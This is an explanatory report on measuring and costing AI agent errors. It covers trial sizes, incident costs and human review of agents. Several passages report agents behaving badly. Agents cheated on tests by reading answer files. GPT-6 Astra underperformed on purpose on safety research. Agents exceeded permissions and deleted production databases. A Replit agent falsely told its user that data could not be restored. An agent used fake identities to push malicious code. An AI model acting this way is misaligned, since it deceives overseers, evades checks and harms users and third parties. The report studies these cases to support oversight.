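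3. She removes the answers. The order database records what the clerk decided, and an agent that reads this record will look better than it is.
4. She runs the exact version she intends to use, with the same instructions, tools and reasoning setting, on a copy of the payment system. The setting can matter as much as the choice of model: Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure at low effort and 68% at the highest.
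5. She mixes the agent's decisions with clerks' decisions on similar cases and has two experienced people grade them all without knowing who made which. This also measures the clerks' error rate, q, which the shop may never have checked.
6. The graders look at what the agent did in the logs as well as what it told the customer. They then put a cost on each error.

The third step deals with a problem that the US standards agency NIST calls solution contamination, where an agent solves a test using information it wouldn't have in real use. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and found that they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. Strongly worded instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% but increased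 it in four models, so removing the answers is more reliable than asking the agent not to look for them.

The clerks' old decisions make a poor answer key. If clerks err in 1% of cases and the graders count every disagreement as the agent's mistake, a perfect agent will appear to have a 1% error rate. Written answer keys can be just as bad. People confirmed that 251 of Kelly and colleagues' question families were easy, but the researchers still had to discard 115 of them because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

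Comparing agents by the cost of their errors can reverse a ranking based on error rate. If one agent makes 20 errors of $150 each in 1,000 cases, it loses $3 per case. If another makes nine errors of $50 each and one of $4,000, it loses $4.45 per case, despite having half the error rate. But the second agent's average depends almost entirely on one error, and another 1,000 cases might contain none like it or three. Most errors are probably minor. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 79% negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would have a good average.

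### How many clean cases are enough

A trial with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting n cases all correct is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean cases | Error rate is probably below |
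|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The $100,000 loss in the refund example had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Showing that an agent's risk is below that takes 30,000 clean cases, which is 30 weeks of the shop's entire inbox. At $2 per case, grading them costs $60,000.

Good agents can also fail such a trial. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error, and one with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still make at least one error in about a quarter of such trials. The manager can plan for this by deciding in advance to run a longer trial and allow one error, which takes about 4,750 cases for a 1-in-1,000 rate.

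Testing for a rare disaster takes fewer runs if testers deliberately create the conditions that cause it. Suppose the agent sometimes repeats a payment, but only when the payment system times out, and timeouts occur in one refund in 100. An overall risk of 1 in 10,000 is then a risk of 1 in 100 per timeout, so 300 clean runs with deliberate timeouts give the same assurance as 30,000 clean ordinary cases. This method works only for causes that somebody has thought of.

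The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble them. Three hundred refunds for the same faulty kettle are closer to one case than to 300. Once customers learn which stories the agent believes, more of them will tell those stories, and a sample from last year's inbox won't include those new cases.

### After a model update

The record covers one version of the agent. The developer can replace the model without the shop doing anything, and the 30,000 clean cases then come from a system the shop no longer uses. Before Kelly and colleagues could run their tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

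Most updates improve a model on average, but they may not improve it for the way a particular deployer uses it. In the same tests, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by nine points on the 16-in-a-row measure when both reasoned at length. On the low reasoning setting, which is cheaper and faster, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 74.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.9%, although the margins of error overlap.

Models also change too quickly for anyone to build a long record of one version. Sixteen of the 18 models in the November paper had come out since late July. A shop that needs 30 weeks of cases would see several new versions before it had collected them.

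The old record still has some use. The manager can keep the agent on a fixed version for as long as the developer offers it, then run the new version on the same cases. If the two versions act differently in only 40 of 3,000 cases, the graders need to review only those 40. The manager should add new cases each time, because if the shop keeps adjusting its instructions until the agent passes the same 3,000, the agent will eventually do well on those cases but not necessarily on others. Changes in the tools or the returns policy also call for a new trial.

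### Agents that cheat or do worse work on purpose

A trial relies on the assumptions that the agent works the same way whether or not somebody is testing it and that its mistakes are unintentional, but either assumption can be wrong.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the average share of runs in which each model cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A grader who checked only whether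 the space was free would have marked the run as a success.

These rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the best model's or no better than Gemini 4 Neon's. Counts of cheating may also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

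Underperformance is harder to detect than cheating because it looks like ordinary difficulty. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as research on making AI safer or as research on making it more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during training, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

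OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. An open refusal would also have been easier to measure because it shows up in the record, and it would have let the deployer give the task to somebody else.

An agent has little reason for ethical doubts about refunds, but it might have some about collecting debts or denying insurance claims. A deployer can look for the problem as OpenAI did, by running the same cases under two descriptions and comparing the results. The trial has to be large, with about 490 cases under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%.

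Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and had early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that this made its own results less informative.

Tests of the same behaviour can give opposite results. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that in simulated security exercises, with some safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios differed, so both results may be right. A buyer who had seen only OpenAI's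 result would have trusted GPT-6 Astra far too much.

The refund desk can reduce this problem by putting unmarked trial cases in the live inbox and by comparing the trial's error rate with the rate that audits find once the agent is at work. Logs are better evidence than the agent's own account. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs.

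### Who can measure independently

Developers know their models best, but they also have an interest in selling them. Deployers have the right cases to test, but they usually can't examine a model before its release or see how it behaves inside the company that made it. Outside evaluators gained more of that access in autumn 2026.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.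 A delay of a few months could make a report appear after a new model has replaced the one it describes.

Other testers have different ties. AISI is part of the British government. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, according to Faisal, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These evaluators can tell a deployer whether a model tends to cheat, deceive or ignore limits, which a trial on 1,000 refunds might never reveal. But they won't measure how often it misjudges a refund claim for a cracked kettle, so the shop has to measure that itself or pay somebody else to. The manager who chose the agent should not grade the trial.

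## Estimating what a failure costs, from recorded incidents

The refund desk's loss of $150 per error was an assumption, like its 2% error rate. The manager can estimate the cost of an ordinary error from her own books. She has no history of rare, large losses, so she has to learn about them from other people's failures, and few of those people have published what they lost.

### A method for costing a failure

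Six things determine the cost of a failure:

- **Direct loss:** money paid out wrongly or data destroyed, minus whatever comes back
- **Recovery work:** the hours that staff and outside help spend undoing the error
- **Harm to third parties:** what customers and others lose, whether or not anyone compensates them
- **Time until detection:** how long the error runs before somebody notices and stops it
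- **Legal and regulatory cost:** lawyers, fines and court orders
- **Work stopped afterwards:** the value of whatever the deployer switches off while it investigates

Time is not a cost in itself, but it multiplies the direct loss:

cost = (loss per hour × hours until somebody stops it) + recovery work + harm to third parties + legal cost + work stopped

Compensation belongs in only one of these terms. If the shop pays a customer who has sued, the payment counts as a legal cost and the customer's loss is not counted.

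In the earlier example, the refund agent got stuck in a loop over a weekend and made 1,250 wrong payments of $80. It paid out $100,000 in 50 hours, or $2,000 an hour. Suppose customers return 40% of the money, leaving a loss of $60,000. Writing to 1,250 people takes a clerk about 104 hours, which costs $3,100 at $30 an hour, and the bank and a lawyer charge $5,000. The shop also switches the agent off for two weeks, so clerks settle 2,000 refunds at $7.50 each instead of the $2.90 that the checked agent costs, which adds $9,200. The total is about $77,000. If an alarm had gone off after two hours, the agent would have paid out only $4,000, and the two-week pause would have been the largest cost.

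Customers with valid claims would also have waited longer for their money. The manager has no figure for that, and she should write "unknown", since leaving it out would count it as zero in the total.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database its customers depend on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Each step lacked a check that could have stopped the agent or limited the damage.

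1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Written rules told it not to do anything destructive unless asked, but nothing forced it to stop and ask.
2. It needed an access token to delete the volume, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Nothing kept the agent away from credentials that nobody had given it.
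3. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. But the hosting company, Railway, gave every such token full power over the account, including the power to delete, and didn't warn him. A token limited to domains would have been useless to the agent.
4. The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. Nothing made it check whether live data was stored there too.
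5. Railway carried out the deletion on a single request, with no confirmation. It also had no waiting period for requests made by software, although its dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the same action, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.
6. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared with it. PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere, and its latest usable backup was three months old.

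Most of these missing checks are ordinary precautions with passwords, permissions and backups, and they would have helped just as much against a careless employee.

Crane wrote his account within two days, when he was angry with both suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. Railway has confirmed the most important technical point, that the deletion took effect immediately. Crane also published an explanation, generated by the agent, that it had guessed and broken its rules. The explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not that answer gives the real cause.

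There had been a warning eleven days earlier, on 13 April, when another Railway customer lost a volume. In a help-forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the same command was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

Detection was quick, and Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but recovery was slow. The next morning, a Saturday, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving at their counters. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, and expected the billing records to take weeks to repair. Railway then recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, puts the disruption at 30 hours.

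Nobody has published a total for the losses. Third parties may well have lost more than PocketOS. If 50 rental companies each lost a day of one employee's time, worth $200, their combined loss would be $10,000, but Crane doesn't give the number of customers. The loss also depended heavily on whether Railway could recover the data, which PocketOS still didn't know after 30 hours. If it couldn't, the same nine-second error would have meant losing three months of bookings.

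### Replit, and three cases with a sum attached

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit, and posted about it daily. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The live data had not been separated from the copy used for development, a safeguard Replit added afterwards. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. A deployer who believed the agent would have lost the data permanently instead of for a short time.

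Lemkin published no total either. Crane mentions another deletion, of a website's content system, that supposedly cost $57,000, but he gives no breakdown.

Figures for what a failure cost are easier to find outside software, because courts and public contracts record them. In the three cases below, a business passed on something false that AI had written, so the figures show the cost of unchecked output rather than of an agent's actions.

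In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. ChatGPT had invented 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, and he had filed the brief without rereading it. Looking up all 23 would have taken him a few hours.

The following month, the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report. An academic had noticed that the report cited works that don't exist. The repayment doesn't include the time officials spent on the faulty version or any damage to Deloitte's reputation.

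In the third, older case, Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812, including interest and fees. Arguing the case probably cost Air Canada more than that. If the chatbot had given 1,000 customers the same answer, the discounts alone would have come to roughly C$650,000, but most of those customers would never have gone to a tribunal.

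### How fast automated action can lose money

The best-documented case of a fast loss long predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still ran an old function, which began sending orders to the stock market without registering that they had been filled. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

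Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to malfunction too. The Commission added a $12 million penalty. Knight needed $400 million from investors to survive, and a competitor acquired it the following year.

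A language model takes seconds to produce each request, so one agent could not trade at that speed by itself. But an agent can start a program that can, and a deployer can run hundreds of agents at once. Speed also matters less when a single action does enough damage, as it did at PocketOS.

### Failures in testing and internal use

Some of the most widely reported incidents of 2026 arose while developers and evaluators, rather than deployers, were testing agents or using them internally, often with safeguards switched off. These incidents are still useful for estimating costs because the organisations involved recorded what they did afterwards in unusual detail.

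In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

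AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It attributes part of the behaviour to a mistake in its own setup, which in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the follow-up work took much longer. AISI halted all related evaluations, contacted the people affected and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

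Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and reached data reserved for paying users. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

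On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a tip about a sighting that had never happened, and the error went unnoticed for a long time. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was a police site about unsolved murders. Staff had told it not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

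The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable. If the tip had looked more credible, detectives might have spent those weeks investigating it.

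Other errors took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

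The largest cost of incidents like these may be the work that stops afterwards. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. An invented tip that nobody read helped prompt this change, and Anthropic has not estimated what the change cost.

Near misses also help estimate losses that could have happened. Suppose that one maintainer in 20 would have accepted the malicious code, and that accepting it would have caused $1 million in damage. The attempt had an expected cost of $50,000, even though the only actual loss was a few hours of a volunteer's time. Nobody knows either number, but a deployer who records near misses as zero will underestimate L.

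### What is known about each case

| Case | Direct loss | Recovery work | Third parties | Time until detection | Legal and regulatory | Work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Data, later recovered | At least a day; sum unknown | Rental companies without bookings; sum unknown | Minutes | Lawyers contacted; sum unknown | About 30 hours of disruption |
| Replit | Data, later recovered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
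| California lawyer | Unknown | Unknown | Client and court; sum unknown | Until the appeal | $10,000 fine | Unknown |
| Deloitte | Part of A$440,000 | Corrected report; sum unknown | Unknown | Weeks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Air Canada | None beyond the award | Unknown | Other misled customers unknown | Until the customer claimed | C$812, plus unknown defence costs | Unknown |
| Knight Capital | Over $460 million | Unknown | Unknown | 45 minutes to stop | $12 million penalty | Unknown |
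| AISI test | None found | About 40,000 transcripts searched | Maintainer's time | Up to three days | Unknown | Related evaluations halted |
| Police tip | None | Unknown | Police time; sum unknown | 81 days until police knew | Unknown | Live web access for internal tests |

Adding up the known figures would understate the total for each case, usually by a wide margin, and the two deletions have no known figures to add.

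### Incident counts and the missing denominator

Public databases collect incidents but rarely record how much money was lost. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page mentions the disruption to car rental companies but does not estimate the cost. The database relies on press coverage and submitted reports, so it may miss losses mentioned only on a help forum.

The OECD runs an incident monitor with entries written by AI. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", which was true when the story broke but not after Railway recovered the data. The monitor also includes failures in testing, such as the one in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so counting its entries would overstate the number of failures at deployers.

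Calculating a failure rate requires the number of times agents did the work correctly, which even a perfect list of failures would not include. Two of the testing incidents have such a count, and their rates differ greatly depending on which runs are counted. In AISI's challenge, agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or one in 12. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 alone at nine of 43. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents it already knew about, or one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably came from settings in which the model had no internet access and could not have reached anyone. A refund agent's rate could lie almost anywhere between one in 12 and one in 120 million.

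The estimate also depends on what is counted. The AISI test can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Anthropic's four incidents all involved tests built by the same partner, so they are closer to one mistake than to four.

#### Surveys

Loss estimates from surveys are much larger than those from case records. In a 2025 EY survey of 975 executives, 99% reported that their organisation had lost money because of AI-related risks, and EY put the average loss at $4.4 million. The organisations were large, and the risks included regulatory breaches and setbacks to sustainability goals as well as wrong output. Executives answering such surveys are also estimating, since few companies keep accounts of what AI errors cost them. EY benefits from a high figure because it sells advice on managing AI risks, just as a developer benefits from calling the impact of its own incidents minimal.

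Other surveys show a cost that incident databases miss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which about 60% of business leaders had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. If publicity about failures causes some of that delay, each failure also costs companies that were not involved.

#### Incidents compared with usage

Trout and colleagues also made the most serious attempt so far to supply a denominator, so that incidents could be expressed as a rate, like road deaths per mile driven. They built two indices that both start at 1 in 2023.

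The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish about banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

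The ratio still falls in 44 of the 45 combinations that leave out one or two of the data series. Leaving out any single series gives a final ratio between 11.2% and 30.9%. In the one exception, the only incident data left are the companies' own disclosures, which have almost no data for 2023.

The ratio is much less informative about AI agents. A banned account usually means that a person misused a chatbot, not that an agent made a mistake. Most of the usage is by consumers, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their failures. The simplest comparison uses only OpenAI's figures. Between 2024 and 2025, actions against harmful content grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only slightly, to 87.5% of its 2024 level. Better detection may explain some of the growth in actions, but changes in detection also affect the main index.

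Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including that three yearly figures cannot establish a trend and that the ratio leaves out the size of losses. If the average incident in 2025 cost more than 5.1 times as much as in 2023, losses per unit of usage rose even though incidents per unit fell.

### Typical losses and tail losses

Most recorded failures seem to cost little, and the user reports and tests in the previous section suggest the same. But recorded cases are a biased sample. Small errors rarely make the news, so published cases make failures look more expensive than they usually are. Errors that nobody notices, like the refund agent's overpayments, are never recorded.

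An average of recorded losses is nearly useless because one large loss can dominate it. The sums for Air Canada, the California lawyer, Deloitte (counting its whole fee) and Knight Capital average about $115 million in US dollars. Without Knight Capital, the average is about $100,000.

Insurers often describe losses of this kind with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α. The smaller α is, the more the total depends on rare, huge losses. The most expensive 1% of incidents account for 10% of all losses if α is 2, but 46% if α is 1.2. Nobody has enough data to estimate α for AI agents.

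Trout and colleagues think that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The claims in those lawsuits are allegations, and they concern chatbots rather than agents. Even if the technology stayed the same, the worst incident would tend to become more severe as the number of incidents grew, because each one is another chance of an extreme loss. If losses follow a power law with exponent α, the largest of n losses grows roughly with n^(1/α). A 3.77-fold rise in incidents would then about double the largest loss if α were 2 and triple it if α were 1.2. An increase in the largest loss is therefore weak evidence that agents have become more dangerous, although the cause matters little to anyone who has to pay for that loss.

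The manager of the refund desk can still put numbers on both kinds of loss. For the typical one, she can use the costs that her graders assigned to each error in the trial. For the tail loss, she can start from what the agent is able to do:

largest direct loss = largest payment × payments per hour × hours until somebody stops it

With a limit of $200 per refund and one payment a minute, the agent can lose $12,000 an hour. Over an unattended weekend of 50 hours, it can lose $600,000, or the balance of the account if that is smaller. If somebody checks the total every two hours, the possible loss falls to $24,000. She doesn't know how likely the loop is, but she can calculate how much each hour of earlier detection reduces the possible loss.

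## Checking by people: what reviewers catch and miss

A failure does less damage when it is found sooner, but someone has to look for it. On the refund desk, a clerk does this and can check the agent's plan, each action before the agent takes it, the run while it is under way, or the finished result.

| What the clerk checks | What she sees | What it costs | What she can stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
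| The plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A few minutes for each job or kind of case | A misread goal or a bad method |
| Each action | One request, such as "Refund $80 to this card" | Seconds per request, but many requests, and the agent waits | A wrong payment, if the request itself looks wrong |
| The run as it happens | A growing log of steps | Her attention the whole time | A loop or a detour, if she notices before the next payment |
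| The result | The finished work, and the log if she opens it | The most reading per case | Only what the shop can still undo |

Approving every action takes a lot of time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with a short description of the action, and 33 to 39 seconds when the screen also showed the agent's earlier actions. The kettle refund took about seven tool calls. At 16 seconds per call, a clerk handling 1,000 such refunds a week would spend about 31 hours approving every call, or about nine hours approving only the payments and emails.

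Software developers, who have more practice with agents than most people, check mainly at the beginning and the end. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers drafted plans with the agent, broke large jobs into small ones and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched a run. An agent that had gone wrong was hard to correct midway, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Reviewing the result could take several rounds, because each fix the agent made might have changed other parts of the code. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most gave their agents small tasks, and waiting for the result is riskier when a job runs overnight.

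A result can also be right for the wrong reason. Passi and Singh describe a laboratory that asked agents to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. One agent's averages fell within the accepted range, so a reviewer who checked only the output would have accepted them. When the team checked the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average. The refund agent could make a similar mistake if a customer had two $80 orders and it picked the wrong one. The payment would be correct, but the same method would fail with the next customer.

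### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on what people catch, comparing users' review of commands in Claude Code with review by its own software. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

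Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved and missed six that testers refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

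With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. But the testers may not have behaved as people do at work, because they had nothing at risk if they approved a command carelessly. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results a week before making that product the default on several of its plans. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were easier to recognise as dangerous than many real ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the experiment, so it is hard to say how many false blocks would come with the classifier's higher catch rate.

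Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with classifier approval. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible for someone who knows the system well and reviews one important change a day, but the experiment included no such reviewers.

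People catch far more problems when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two threats in three, but around 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. If a refund clerk's agent errs in 2% of cases, that rate is much closer to the one in Anthropic's sessions than to the one in the game.

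Players in the game missed 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, but 35.0% of commands that went beyond the task, for example to read stored passwords. They approved the most-missed command 64.7% of the time. Its name suggested a routine analysis, although the log just above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete old build files. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

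### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the figure as 93% in March. These high rates don't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they think harder about larger decisions. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because they want the work done differently.

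Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of the prompts. By June, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files.

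### Reviewers who approve more with experience

Reviewers also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' work to 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise from the first half to the second was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last.

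The agents might simply have improved during the year. To test this, Yu and colleagues estimated how each reviewer's approvals varied with the date and with the number of reviews already done. Experience predicted approval, and the date hardly did. But a reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer had done only 17 reviews, so the estimate only roughly separates the effect of experience from that of the date.

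They also found that the median size of changes had stayed flat, so later changes were not typically smaller and easier to approve. Reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone either. In the same projects, approval of agents' changes rose while approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that none of these controls measures the quality of the agents' code. They interpret the drop in comments as a drop in effort, and the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to comment less. But better code would also get fewer comments, so some of the extra trust may be deserved.

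### Why people miss errors

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people also keep clicking "allow" because they have work to deliver.

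Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial at Anthropic by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested how far experts defer when there is no single right answer. Fifty professional analysts used an AI agent to assess a programme and recommend whether to continue it. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

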